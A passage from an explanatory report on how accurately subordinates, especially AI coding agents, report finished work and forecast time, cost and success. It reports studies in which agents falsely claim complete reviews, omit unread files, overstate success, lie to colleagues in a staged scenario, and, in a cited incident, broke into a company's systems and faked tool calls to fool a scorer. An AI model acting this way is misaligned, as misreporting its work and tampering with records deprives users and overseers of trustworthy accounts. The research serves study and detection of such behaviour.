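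Straight-line pay also gives managers no reason to forecast carefully. Their bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so they lose nothing by guessing or by giving the date the boss would like to hear. Weitzman thought paying only for results might suit work that needs no coordination, but that planners otherwise need to know in advance roughly who will produce what. A principal can probably follow Jensen if nobody else is waiting for the job, but when a railway has to hire drivers for the opening, it seems worth paying something for an accurate date and putting up with some gaming.

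### Leaders who welcome bad news

The principal's reaction is the most direct reward for an honest report. Jensen describes the new chief executive of a large multinational who demanded ambitious budgets and left bonuses tied to meeting them. Within months everyone else knew that the company would miss the budgets, but he found out only at the last minute and lost his job as a result.

Jensen cites two lawsuits alleging that companies punished people for giving warnings. Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales at Lucent, claimed that the company forced her out after she told its chief executive that his growth projections were too high. James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, claimed that he was fired for objecting to the company's accounts. Xerox called his claims baseless, but later restated three years of results and admitted misapplying accounting rules. Cases like these may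 explain why people keep quiet, but they don't establish that a more welcoming leader would hear more warnings.

Some evidence suggests that one would. In the survey of 561 project managers mentioned earlier, people reported more truthfully to executives who were candid with them. In the 1990s the psychologist Amy Edmondson compared hospital units and found that those where nurses thought better of their manager recorded more drug errors. She had expected fewer, and her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes. Neither study assigned leaders at random, so both results could have other explanations.

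Edmondson's result also means that a leader who welcomes bad news can look worse to superiors. Suppose one department reports 10 of its 12 late jobs and another reports 4 of its 20. A principal who counts reported delays will prefer the second department and may well promote its head. Checking a random sample of jobs in both departments would show that the first has fewer delays and hides fewer of them.

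## How accurately AI agents report the work they have done

When a user gives a coding agent a job, the agent's language model replies with a *tool call*, such as a request to open a file. A program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next call. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user instead.

Many users read only an agent's report of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers use such reports to decide what to accept or investigate. Another agent that picks up the work later may rely on the same report. Researchers can check an agent's completion claims far more easily than a contractor's because the transcript of the agent's work still exists.

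An *overclaim* is a statement by an agent that it did work its transcript shows it did not do. For example, an agent overclaims if a user asks it to review 100 files and it opens only 80 but reports that it reviewed them all.

- If the agent reports that it read all 100, it has overclaimed.
- If it reports that it read 80 and names the other 20, it has made an honest admission. The job is incomplete, but the report is accurate.
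- If it describes its findings and never mentions the 20 unread files, that is an omission. Nothing in the report is false, but the user will probably assume that the agent read everything.

An agent can also do the job badly without overclaiming, for example by reading all 100 files, saying so, and missing the most serious fault in them.

### Reviews with unread files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five reviewing jobs, together called OverclaimBench. The researchers planted defects in the files to see what an incomplete review would miss.

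| Job | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review of a computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | The service checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
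| Planning a software team's next few weeks | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

They ran twelve models 20 times on each job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The neutral prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. The largest set of files took up only 76% of what the most limited of the eight proprietary models could read at once, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

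A program searched each transcript for lines that appeared in only one file, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one such line from it. For each run with unread files, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of files and classified the report as an overclaim, an omission or an admission.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these they claimed a complete review, in 213 they did not mention the unread files, and in 152 they disclosed them. Agents therefore misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Even if they also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where they had read every file, more than half of their claims of a complete review were false.

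Some reports greatly overstated the work done. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions were sometimes harder to notice. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported one incomplete review much more accurately. It said that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 proofs it had not read.

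The models differed a lot in how they handled gaps:

| Model | Runs with unread files | Of those: false claim | Silence | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
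| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Grok-4.6 looks like the most honest model if only false claims count, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gaps in its review, but in most of the runs with gaps it still claimed the review was complete.

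A false claim also gave the user little idea of how much the agent had left unread. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so these claims had very little discrimination, in the sense used for human subordinates.

#### What the false claims concealed

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read every file. The unread files seem to be the main reason. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

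Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%) than agents that made false claims, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. So a false claim doesn't indicate an unusually poor review, but it does more harm than an admission because it gives the user no reason to look again.

#### How far to trust these figures

The test of whether an agent had completed its reading was lenient, and a stricter one would have found more false claims. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the agent saw less than half of the lines. In another run that counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol saw 57% of the lines in the proofs and reported that it had read all 240.

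Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs, with large sets of files and scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. The percentages therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and are probably too high for agents' work in general. They also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse.

Smyth and colleagues had the AI judge classify every incomplete run eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs, and most disagreements between its verdicts were between overclaim and omission, which both count as misleading. The judge could still have repeated the same mistake, but the program established which files the agents had left unread without relying on the judge.

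### Handing work to subagents

Some agents can start other agents, called *subagents*, to do part of a job. The main agent then reports on work it did not do itself, much like a manager. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents with six models on the same five jobs. They required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
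|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that misled the user | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all reviews that misled the user | 46.0% | 30.5% |

With subagents, the share of all reviews that were misleading fell by a third. Smyth and colleagues correctly conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because agents admitted an even smaller share of the gaps that remained. But the share of all reviews that mislead matters more to a user who doesn't know in advance which reviews will be incomplete.

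The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% is also hard to interpret. It came from the Claude models, and the reviews that stayed incomplete despite subagents may have differed in kind. For example, an agent may be less likely to mention a gap of two files than one of fifty.

### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues measured how often reports go wrong in ordinary work, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions and compared it with the transcript up to that point. They called a claim *unfaithful* if the record contradicted it or it went beyond what the record established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

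The researchers used a separate sample of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when there were ten |
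| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A definite cause for silent audio, which no test had isolated |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | A new version declared healthy after a check of the old one |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims contained more than one kind of error.)

The agents had often done a lot of real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the system it would run on and assured the user it would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it. TSB's board made a similar mistake when it treated SABIS's expectations as evidence that the work was ready.

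Only 13 of the 339 claims were mainly wrong about whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed, so a user who checked only that the agent had carried out each step would miss most of these errors. But the sample contains only errors that users noticed. This probably makes overstated success look more common than it is, because users are more likely to notice a feature that still doesn't work than a file the agent never read.

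#### The cost of sorting them out

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, but the longest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude time the agent spent waiting for the user, so they omit most of the user's own work.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. They would have lost some time and been somewhat annoyed anyway, because the software was broken and someone had to fix it. An accurate report would have spared them only the time and annoyance that came from believing the software worked.

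#### A detector for false claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each one with the transcript. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error listed above. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The published percentages imply that about 484 of these claims were unfaithful, with roughly the following results:

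| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

*F1* combines the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags. *Macro-F1* averages this score with the equivalent score for faithful claims. Most claims were faithful and easy to recognise, so macro-F1 makes the baseline look better than it was at the main task of detecting unfaithful claims, where it missed two in five.

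FaithDetector's results may make it look somewhat better than it is. The team that developed it also decided which claims were unfaithful, so the detector and the labels could share errors. The baseline was given no definition of "unfaithful", which may explain some of the gap between the two systems. FaithDetector also flagged an agent's report that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had confirmed it, although the installation normally creates that file. Users would find such flags tiresome, but there were few of them.

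### Why the two headline rates don't compare

The 80.4% figure is a share of incomplete reviews, in which the agent did not read all the files, whereas 37.24% is a share of all reports. The two figures therefore don't show that agents are about twice as honest in real projects as in tests. Across all 1,140 OverclaimBench runs, 54.6% misled the user and 35.9% contained a false claim of a complete review.

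The closeness of 35.9% and 37.24% is a coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. Smyth and colleagues checked only whether the agent was open about which files it had read, so an agent that read everything and then invented a test result would have passed. Yang and colleagues would have counted the invented result, but not a failure to mention unread files, since an omission is not a claim. The tasks also differed: one team sought tasks that would produce overclaims, and the other used whatever developers were already doing. A fair comparison would need to apply one definition to both sets of transcripts.

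Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. This is a share of the problems found, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are inaccurate.

### What users notice and what developers publish

Complaints are a poor guide to how often agents misreport their work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for complaints about how they handled delegated work, and sorted these into 23 kinds of failure. Of 6,623 complaints, 10.3% were about agents reporting actions they never took. One user described finding that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

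Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users about the same failures. How often a failure came up on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had encountered it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Participants tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice, and they rated false reports of work as both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, so the individual ratings are imprecise.

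Participants were much less troubled by an agent that stopped before finishing, which suggests that most users would readily forgive an honest admission. Some participants had stopped relying on agents' reports altogether, including one who now always looks at code changes before accepting them.

Developers test for false reports too, and publish some of their results in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion, and in the Opus 5 card Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

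Other results cover related but broader problems. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the flags cover misaligned behaviour in general and OverclaimBench did not include Astra, so false completion claims may have fallen by more or less than half, or not at all.

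### Whether agents know that a claim is false

When an agent overclaims, the text it is working from already contains the evidence against the claim, but the model may fail to use it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model seems to have described the proof it expected to find. It restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference, and certified that it had checked the argument line by line.

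In one of the real sessions, the agent apparently made a similar mistake by assuming a result instead of checking it. A user reported that some database tables were missing, and the agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. The agent re-examined the code only after the user got the same errors again, and it then found that the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

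Some falsification does look deliberate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an AI testing organisation, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected an automated scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Faking tool calls goes beyond writing a false report, because it tampers with the record that a principal would use to check the report.

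The best evidence about awareness comes from *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), which simulates a company where AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because he has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents have instructions to keep private information secret, and another agent keeps pressing them for reasons. An agent therefore can't get its employee away from Bob, keep the secret and give an honest reason all at once.

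Taraz and colleagues ran 140 such agents on seven models whose written reasoning they could read, and 135 of the agents tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other job. Another 66 misled their colleagues using only true statements, and the other 28 did neither.

In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the claim was false. But 18 of those 20 agents then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. The other 21 gave no sign of noticing that the claim was false, although each had read the contradicting fact earlier in the run. Many of these agents can't be neatly classified by whether they knew the claim was false.

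Telling agents never to lie made little difference to the number of false claims, which was 28 in one set of 100 agents and 30 in the other. The number of false claims without any acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16. These numbers are small, but the instruction may have made agents less likely to express doubts without making them less likely to lie.

This one staged scenario does not show that about half of all overclaims are made knowingly. Its agents misled colleagues about their reasons to protect someone, while an agent that overclaims misleads its own user about finished work and usually has no secret to keep. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced an answer. A principal can compare it with the agent's report, as they might compare a contractor's private schedule with the official date, but the reasoning may be slanted too.

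An agent could also overclaim out of habit, without any belief about whether the claim is true. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training might produce this habit. Graders who can't tell whether the agent did the work may prefer reports that sound complete. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always finish them and never learn to stop claiming completion when they haven't finished. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

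## How well AI agents forecast time, cost and success

Researchers can usually check an agent's forecast within minutes or hours, so they can collect hundreds of forecasts and check them all. On recent evidence, agents tend to overestimate how long jobs will take and underestimate how much of a budget they will use. They also expect to succeed far more often than they do.

### Forecasting minutes

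*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected 222 tasks from 18 existing tests of AI systems, including answering science questions, fixing software, editing slides and training a small model. It asked three agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, how many minutes each task would take. In a separate session, each agent did the task with no time limit.

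| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median time taken | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average ratio of forecast to time taken | 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical miss in either direction | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

(The last two rows use geometric means, so a forecast of half the true time counts as being as far off as a forecast of double.)

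Fable 5.1 had little bias, but its individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by 3 would reduce its typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, if the logarithms of its errors follow a bell curve. A similar correction would barely help the other two agents, because most of their error is scatter.

The models did forecast longer times for longer tasks. When one task took twice as long as another, Fable's and Sol's forecasts were typically about 1.9 times as long, and Astra's about 2.2 times. Telling long tasks from short ones is easier when they range from a single question to a large programming job. In an earlier study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had two older models do only one kind of job, rebuilding a program from scratch, and the models forecast about an hour and a half for most of them. Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on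 average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Opus looked well calibrated mainly because its jobs took about as long as its usual forecast. On its runs of under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5.

More information did not reliably improve the forecasts. In a follow-up with Opus 5 and Sol, the researchers let the agents read a program's documentation before forecasting, and then also let them try things out in a test environment. Sol's time forecasts were already too long, and they got longer with the extra information.

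#### Tasks that take seconds

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested how well models forecast their own completion times on 68 short coding, writing and reasoning tasks, which the OpenAI models finished in 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the true time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, more often guessed too low, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the true time. The correlation between forecasts and true times was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o, but the small models' forecasts had no significant correlation with the true times.

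GPT-5 forecast task times more accurately when it was set to reason for longer. Its median forecast fell from 7.8 times the actual time at minimal effort to 3.8 times at high effort, probably because the tasks took longer at high effort, which brought the actual times closer to its forecasts.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, which often differed by a factor of two to four. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they were right 46% to 58% of the time. Garikaparthi chose 11 of these because the harder-sounding task finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two of them right. It seems to judge length by how hard a task sounds, which is often good enough. A principal would also lose little by misjudging some of the pairs, such as one whose tasks took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds.

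Telling GPT-5 how far it had misjudged one task may have improved its time forecasts. Its average forecast fell from 13.2 times the true time on five tasks to 2.3 times on five different tasks. But its forecasts for the second five might have been closer even without the feedback.

On six longer jobs, such as building a web page or cleaning up old code, the forecasts erred in both directions. GPT-5 finished each job in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o ran for 609 to 616 seconds on four of the jobs, which suggests that a time limit stopped it, and its forecasts for three of those four were too short. The same model can therefore overestimate the time for jobs that go smoothly and underestimate it for jobs that get stuck.

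### Time already spent, and working to a set time

Agents can estimate how long their past work took when the transcript lets them work it out. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long they had taken over 23 finished tasks. With the session intact, Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the timestamps and other time cues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. Leaving out ten short science questions reduces these figures to 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The researchers also removed the models' stored reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain all of the increase in error.

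The models in Garikaparthi's study had no time cues for the short tasks, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for work that took 8 seconds. A principal who wants to know how long a run took should time it rather than rely on the agent's estimate.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra stopped within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When told to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times as long.

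Astra typically missed a requested time by a factor of 1.18 but its own forecasts by a factor of 2.9, so its punctuality doesn't show that it can forecast. It also filled some of the time without making progress. Of the 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent went idle after apparently finishing in 14, and spent the end of the run rechecking earlier work in 74. Rechecking can be useful, but for nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest. When an agent meets a deadline, the principal may therefore learn little about how long the work needed.

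### Forecasting budgets

Agents also use *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which often determine what a run costs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can predict how many more tokens they will need. They recorded complete runs first, so that asking for predictions could not change them, and then replayed each run to the same model. After every turn except the last, they paused and asked the model for a range for the tokens still needed. The model could instead say that the task could not be finished within the budget.

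The study used five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. It covered four kinds of work: box-pushing puzzles, searches for facts, real software faults and a simulated warehouse business. In the warehouse, the models forecast weeks, storage space and money instead of tokens.

In all 20 combinations of model and work, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. (The caption of one chart has "most" instead of "all".) This count shows the direction of the errors but not their size, so a principal can't use it to work out how much to add to a forecast.

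The ranges also missed often, containing the true figure between 0% of the time (Qwen on searches) and 50% (Gemini in the warehouse). Agents that did the work better didn't always forecast better. Opus completed more of the searches than Sonnet (76% against 71%), but its ranges contained the true figure less often (23% against 37%). In the warehouse, most forecasts of storage space beat a straight-line projection from past use, but forecasts of cost often did not.

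Agents were slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, agents that had used 60% of the budget still called the task possible more than 70% of the time. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

#### Stopping at the first alarm

Even late alarms can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a principal had stopped each run the first time the agent called it impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These totals hide large differences between kinds of work:

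| Kind of work | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False alarms, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 0–19% | 2 |
| Puzzles | 11–48% | 15 |
| Software faults | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

The warehouse produced 97% of the false alarms. The researchers had set its budgets and targets so that 64 of each model's 128 runs were feasible. GPT-5.2 called all 64 infeasible runs impossible at some point, but it also gave 176 false alarms on the feasible ones. Each run had ten forecasts, so the false alarms must have affected at least 18 feasible runs. A principal who stopped every run that GPT-5.2 called impossible would therefore have stopped more than a quarter of the feasible ones.

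Stopping looks better for software faults, where it would not have ended any successful runs. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs of this kind, and Qwen raised an alarm on 5 of its 40. The savings also don't appear to account for the tokens used to ask for a forecast at every turn.

#### Training agents to forecast

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the puzzles. Before training, only 25.5% of its predictions about whether it could finish were correct. Half of the test cases were possible, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Training on worked examples raised the model's accuracy to about 90%. Some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

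The ranges improved less. They contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after further training with rewards, when their midpoints were typically off by 28%. The paper's summary presents 47% as a ceiling, but similar training reached 57% on searches and 79% for warehouse costs. Even on the puzzles, versions trained to give very wide ranges contained the true figure 85% to 97% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 66% to 183%. On software faults, the trained model's ranges never contained the true figure.

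The reward also encouraged narrow ranges. A range earned nothing if it missed, and otherwise earned more the narrower it was. Suppose a job needs 1,000 more tokens. A range 200 tokens wide that is right 47% of the time earns an average of 0.47 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.38, before a constant multiplier. A range 900 tokens wide that is right 95% of the time earns about 0.10. The version with the highest reward on the puzzles was right only 28% of the time. The low hit rates are therefore partly a result of the scoring and don't show the best a trained agent could do. Asking for a range that should be right 80% of the time would give the agent a clearer target.

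Training without worked examples failed, and in two attempts the model learned to call every task impossible. Models trained on one kind of work kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another, so a principal would probably need to train an agent on the work it will do.

### Forecasting success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that have since been replaced: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of success on each of 100 programming tasks. Before the work began, the second copy could read the code but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed fix. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before answering.

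Each cell in the last three columns gives the average forecast, followed by a discrimination score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen task that succeeded had a higher forecast than one that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Tasks that succeeded | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
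| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Agents were slightly worse at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work than before it began. With only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassured the agents. In one example, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand and named the main risk. Another copy gave 82% after seeing the fix, which failed.

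Agents became less confident during a run. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. But confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. A principal who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

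#### Bug hunting and rescaling

The prompt to look for bugs lowered every model's forecasts of success and cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. It seems to have helped Claude and Gemini tell good fixes from bad, because their forecasts fell more on the failures, although this too could be chance. GPT's forecasts fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt didn't help it tell the two apart.

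A principal could get the same effect from GPT by arithmetic. Kaddour and colleagues tried *Platt scaling*, a form of recalibration that turns a stated chance *s* into

corrected chance = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bs*)),

with *a* and *b* fitted to past results. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated chances and actual success rates among forecasts of similar size. Rescaling GPT's ordinary reviews reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs reduced it only to 0.30.

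The error of 0.01 would probably be larger on new tasks. The paper reports no test of the rule on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Even if the true success rate is exactly 35%, the share of successes in a new set of 100 tasks will typically differ from it by about 4 percentage points, so an error of 1 point probably reflects a close fit to these particular tasks.

Rescaling, like the corrections to reported dates, doesn't improve discrimination, so GPT's score stays at 0.58 as long as *b* is positive. With a score that low, most of the corrected forecasts should end up fairly close to 35%, so they are little help in choosing which fixes to trust.

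The raw forecasts were less accurate than predicting the model's average success rate every time. For GPT, always predicting 35% would give a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), compared with 0.40 for its ordinary reviews and 0.31 after it looked for bugs. The constant prediction also beats the other two models' forecasts, but a principal can use it only if they already know the success rate.

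Some agents overrate their own work, and others underrate it. In early studies, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to predict their scores on program-rebuilding jobs they had just finished. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points, and Sol sometimes predicted a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%. But Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

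### Why minutes come out too high and budgets too low

Agents overestimate time but underestimate tokens, which seems odd because producing tokens takes up much of an agent's time. But the two results come from different experiments, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used none of the models that Lin and colleagues tested. The possible explanations below are inferences from how the experiments worked, and more than one may be right.

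The unit of a forecast may affect whether it is too high or too low. Models are trained on text that describes how many hours jobs take people, but that text probably contains much less about how many tokens a job takes. Models make some allowance for their own speed. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early studies, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times. If the allowance is too small, forecasts in minutes would be too long, but forecasts in tokens would be unaffected. The unit can't explain everything, because forecasts in units of time by Garikaparthi's small models, and by GPT-4o on its ten-minute runs, were often too low.

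The agents that forecast minutes were newer and ran at maximum reasoning effort, while those that forecast budgets ran at low effort or with reasoning turned off. A stronger agent probably makes fewer false starts, so the same forecast may be too low for a weak agent and too high for a strong one. Lin and colleagues did find that weaker models were more optimistic.

**When agents were asked.** The agents forecast minutes once, before starting, but forecast budgets after every turn. A ten-turn puzzle yields nine budget forecasts, and a three-turn puzzle only two. If runs become long because something goes wrong, the forecasts that proved too low will get more weight. But agents were also optimistic in the warehouse, where every run had the same length. In a pilot study of puzzles and searches, they underestimated their total tokens even when Lin and colleagues asked at the start, so the timing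 of the question can't be the whole explanation.

The budget prompts stated the total allowed and the amount used so far, and asked for a tight range. An agent that has used 2,000 of 2,500 tokens and thinks it can finish has to forecast that it will need at most 500 more, even if the recorded run went on to use more than that. The agents that forecast minutes had no such limit.

**What counts as finished.** AgentTime's clock stops when the agent ends its session, whether or not the job is done. If an agent forecasts 15 minutes for a job that needs 20 but stops after 6, the forecast is counted as too long. Agents' overclaims show that they do stop with work undone. Stopping early may not explain most of the overestimates, though, since Astra's score improved on only 23% of tasks when it worked about 12 times as long. Budget forecasts can instead come out too low, because an agent that gets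 stuck and keeps trying uses more tokens than it expected.

The unit and the treatment of unfinished work seem the most likely to matter, but it would take an experiment to separate their effects. Researchers could give the same agents the same tasks and, before work starts, ask for a forecast in minutes in one session and in tokens in another. Half of the prompts would state a limit. The researchers would ask again at a quarter, half and three quarters of each run, count every run equally, and repeat everything at low and high reasoning effort. They would send each agent back to work until its work passed an outside test or it reached a generous cut-off, and record both when it first stopped and when its work passed.

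If the unit is responsible, the same agent will overestimate minutes and underestimate tokens on the same run. Dividing the token forecast by the time forecast would show this. An agent that expects to write 20,000 tokens in 15 minutes assumes a speed of about 22 tokens a second. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured about 80 for Fable 5.1, though running tools also takes time. If early stopping is responsible, forecasts that look too long compared with the first finishing time will look about right, or too short, compared with the second.

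## Which of these methods work on AI agents

A principal can build an AI agent's record much faster than a contractor's. Kaddour and colleagues gave agents 100 programming tasks that took up to about 15 minutes each. A principal who ran ten at a time would have a record of 100 jobs in under three hours. The tasks also come with tests that determine whether each job succeeded.

### When the model changes

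Using past records to correct a subordinate's reports works only if the subordinate keeps reporting in the same way. An AI agent is probably more consistent than most people while its model, tools and instructions stay the same. But its developer can replace the model overnight, and the new model's reports may be wrong by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

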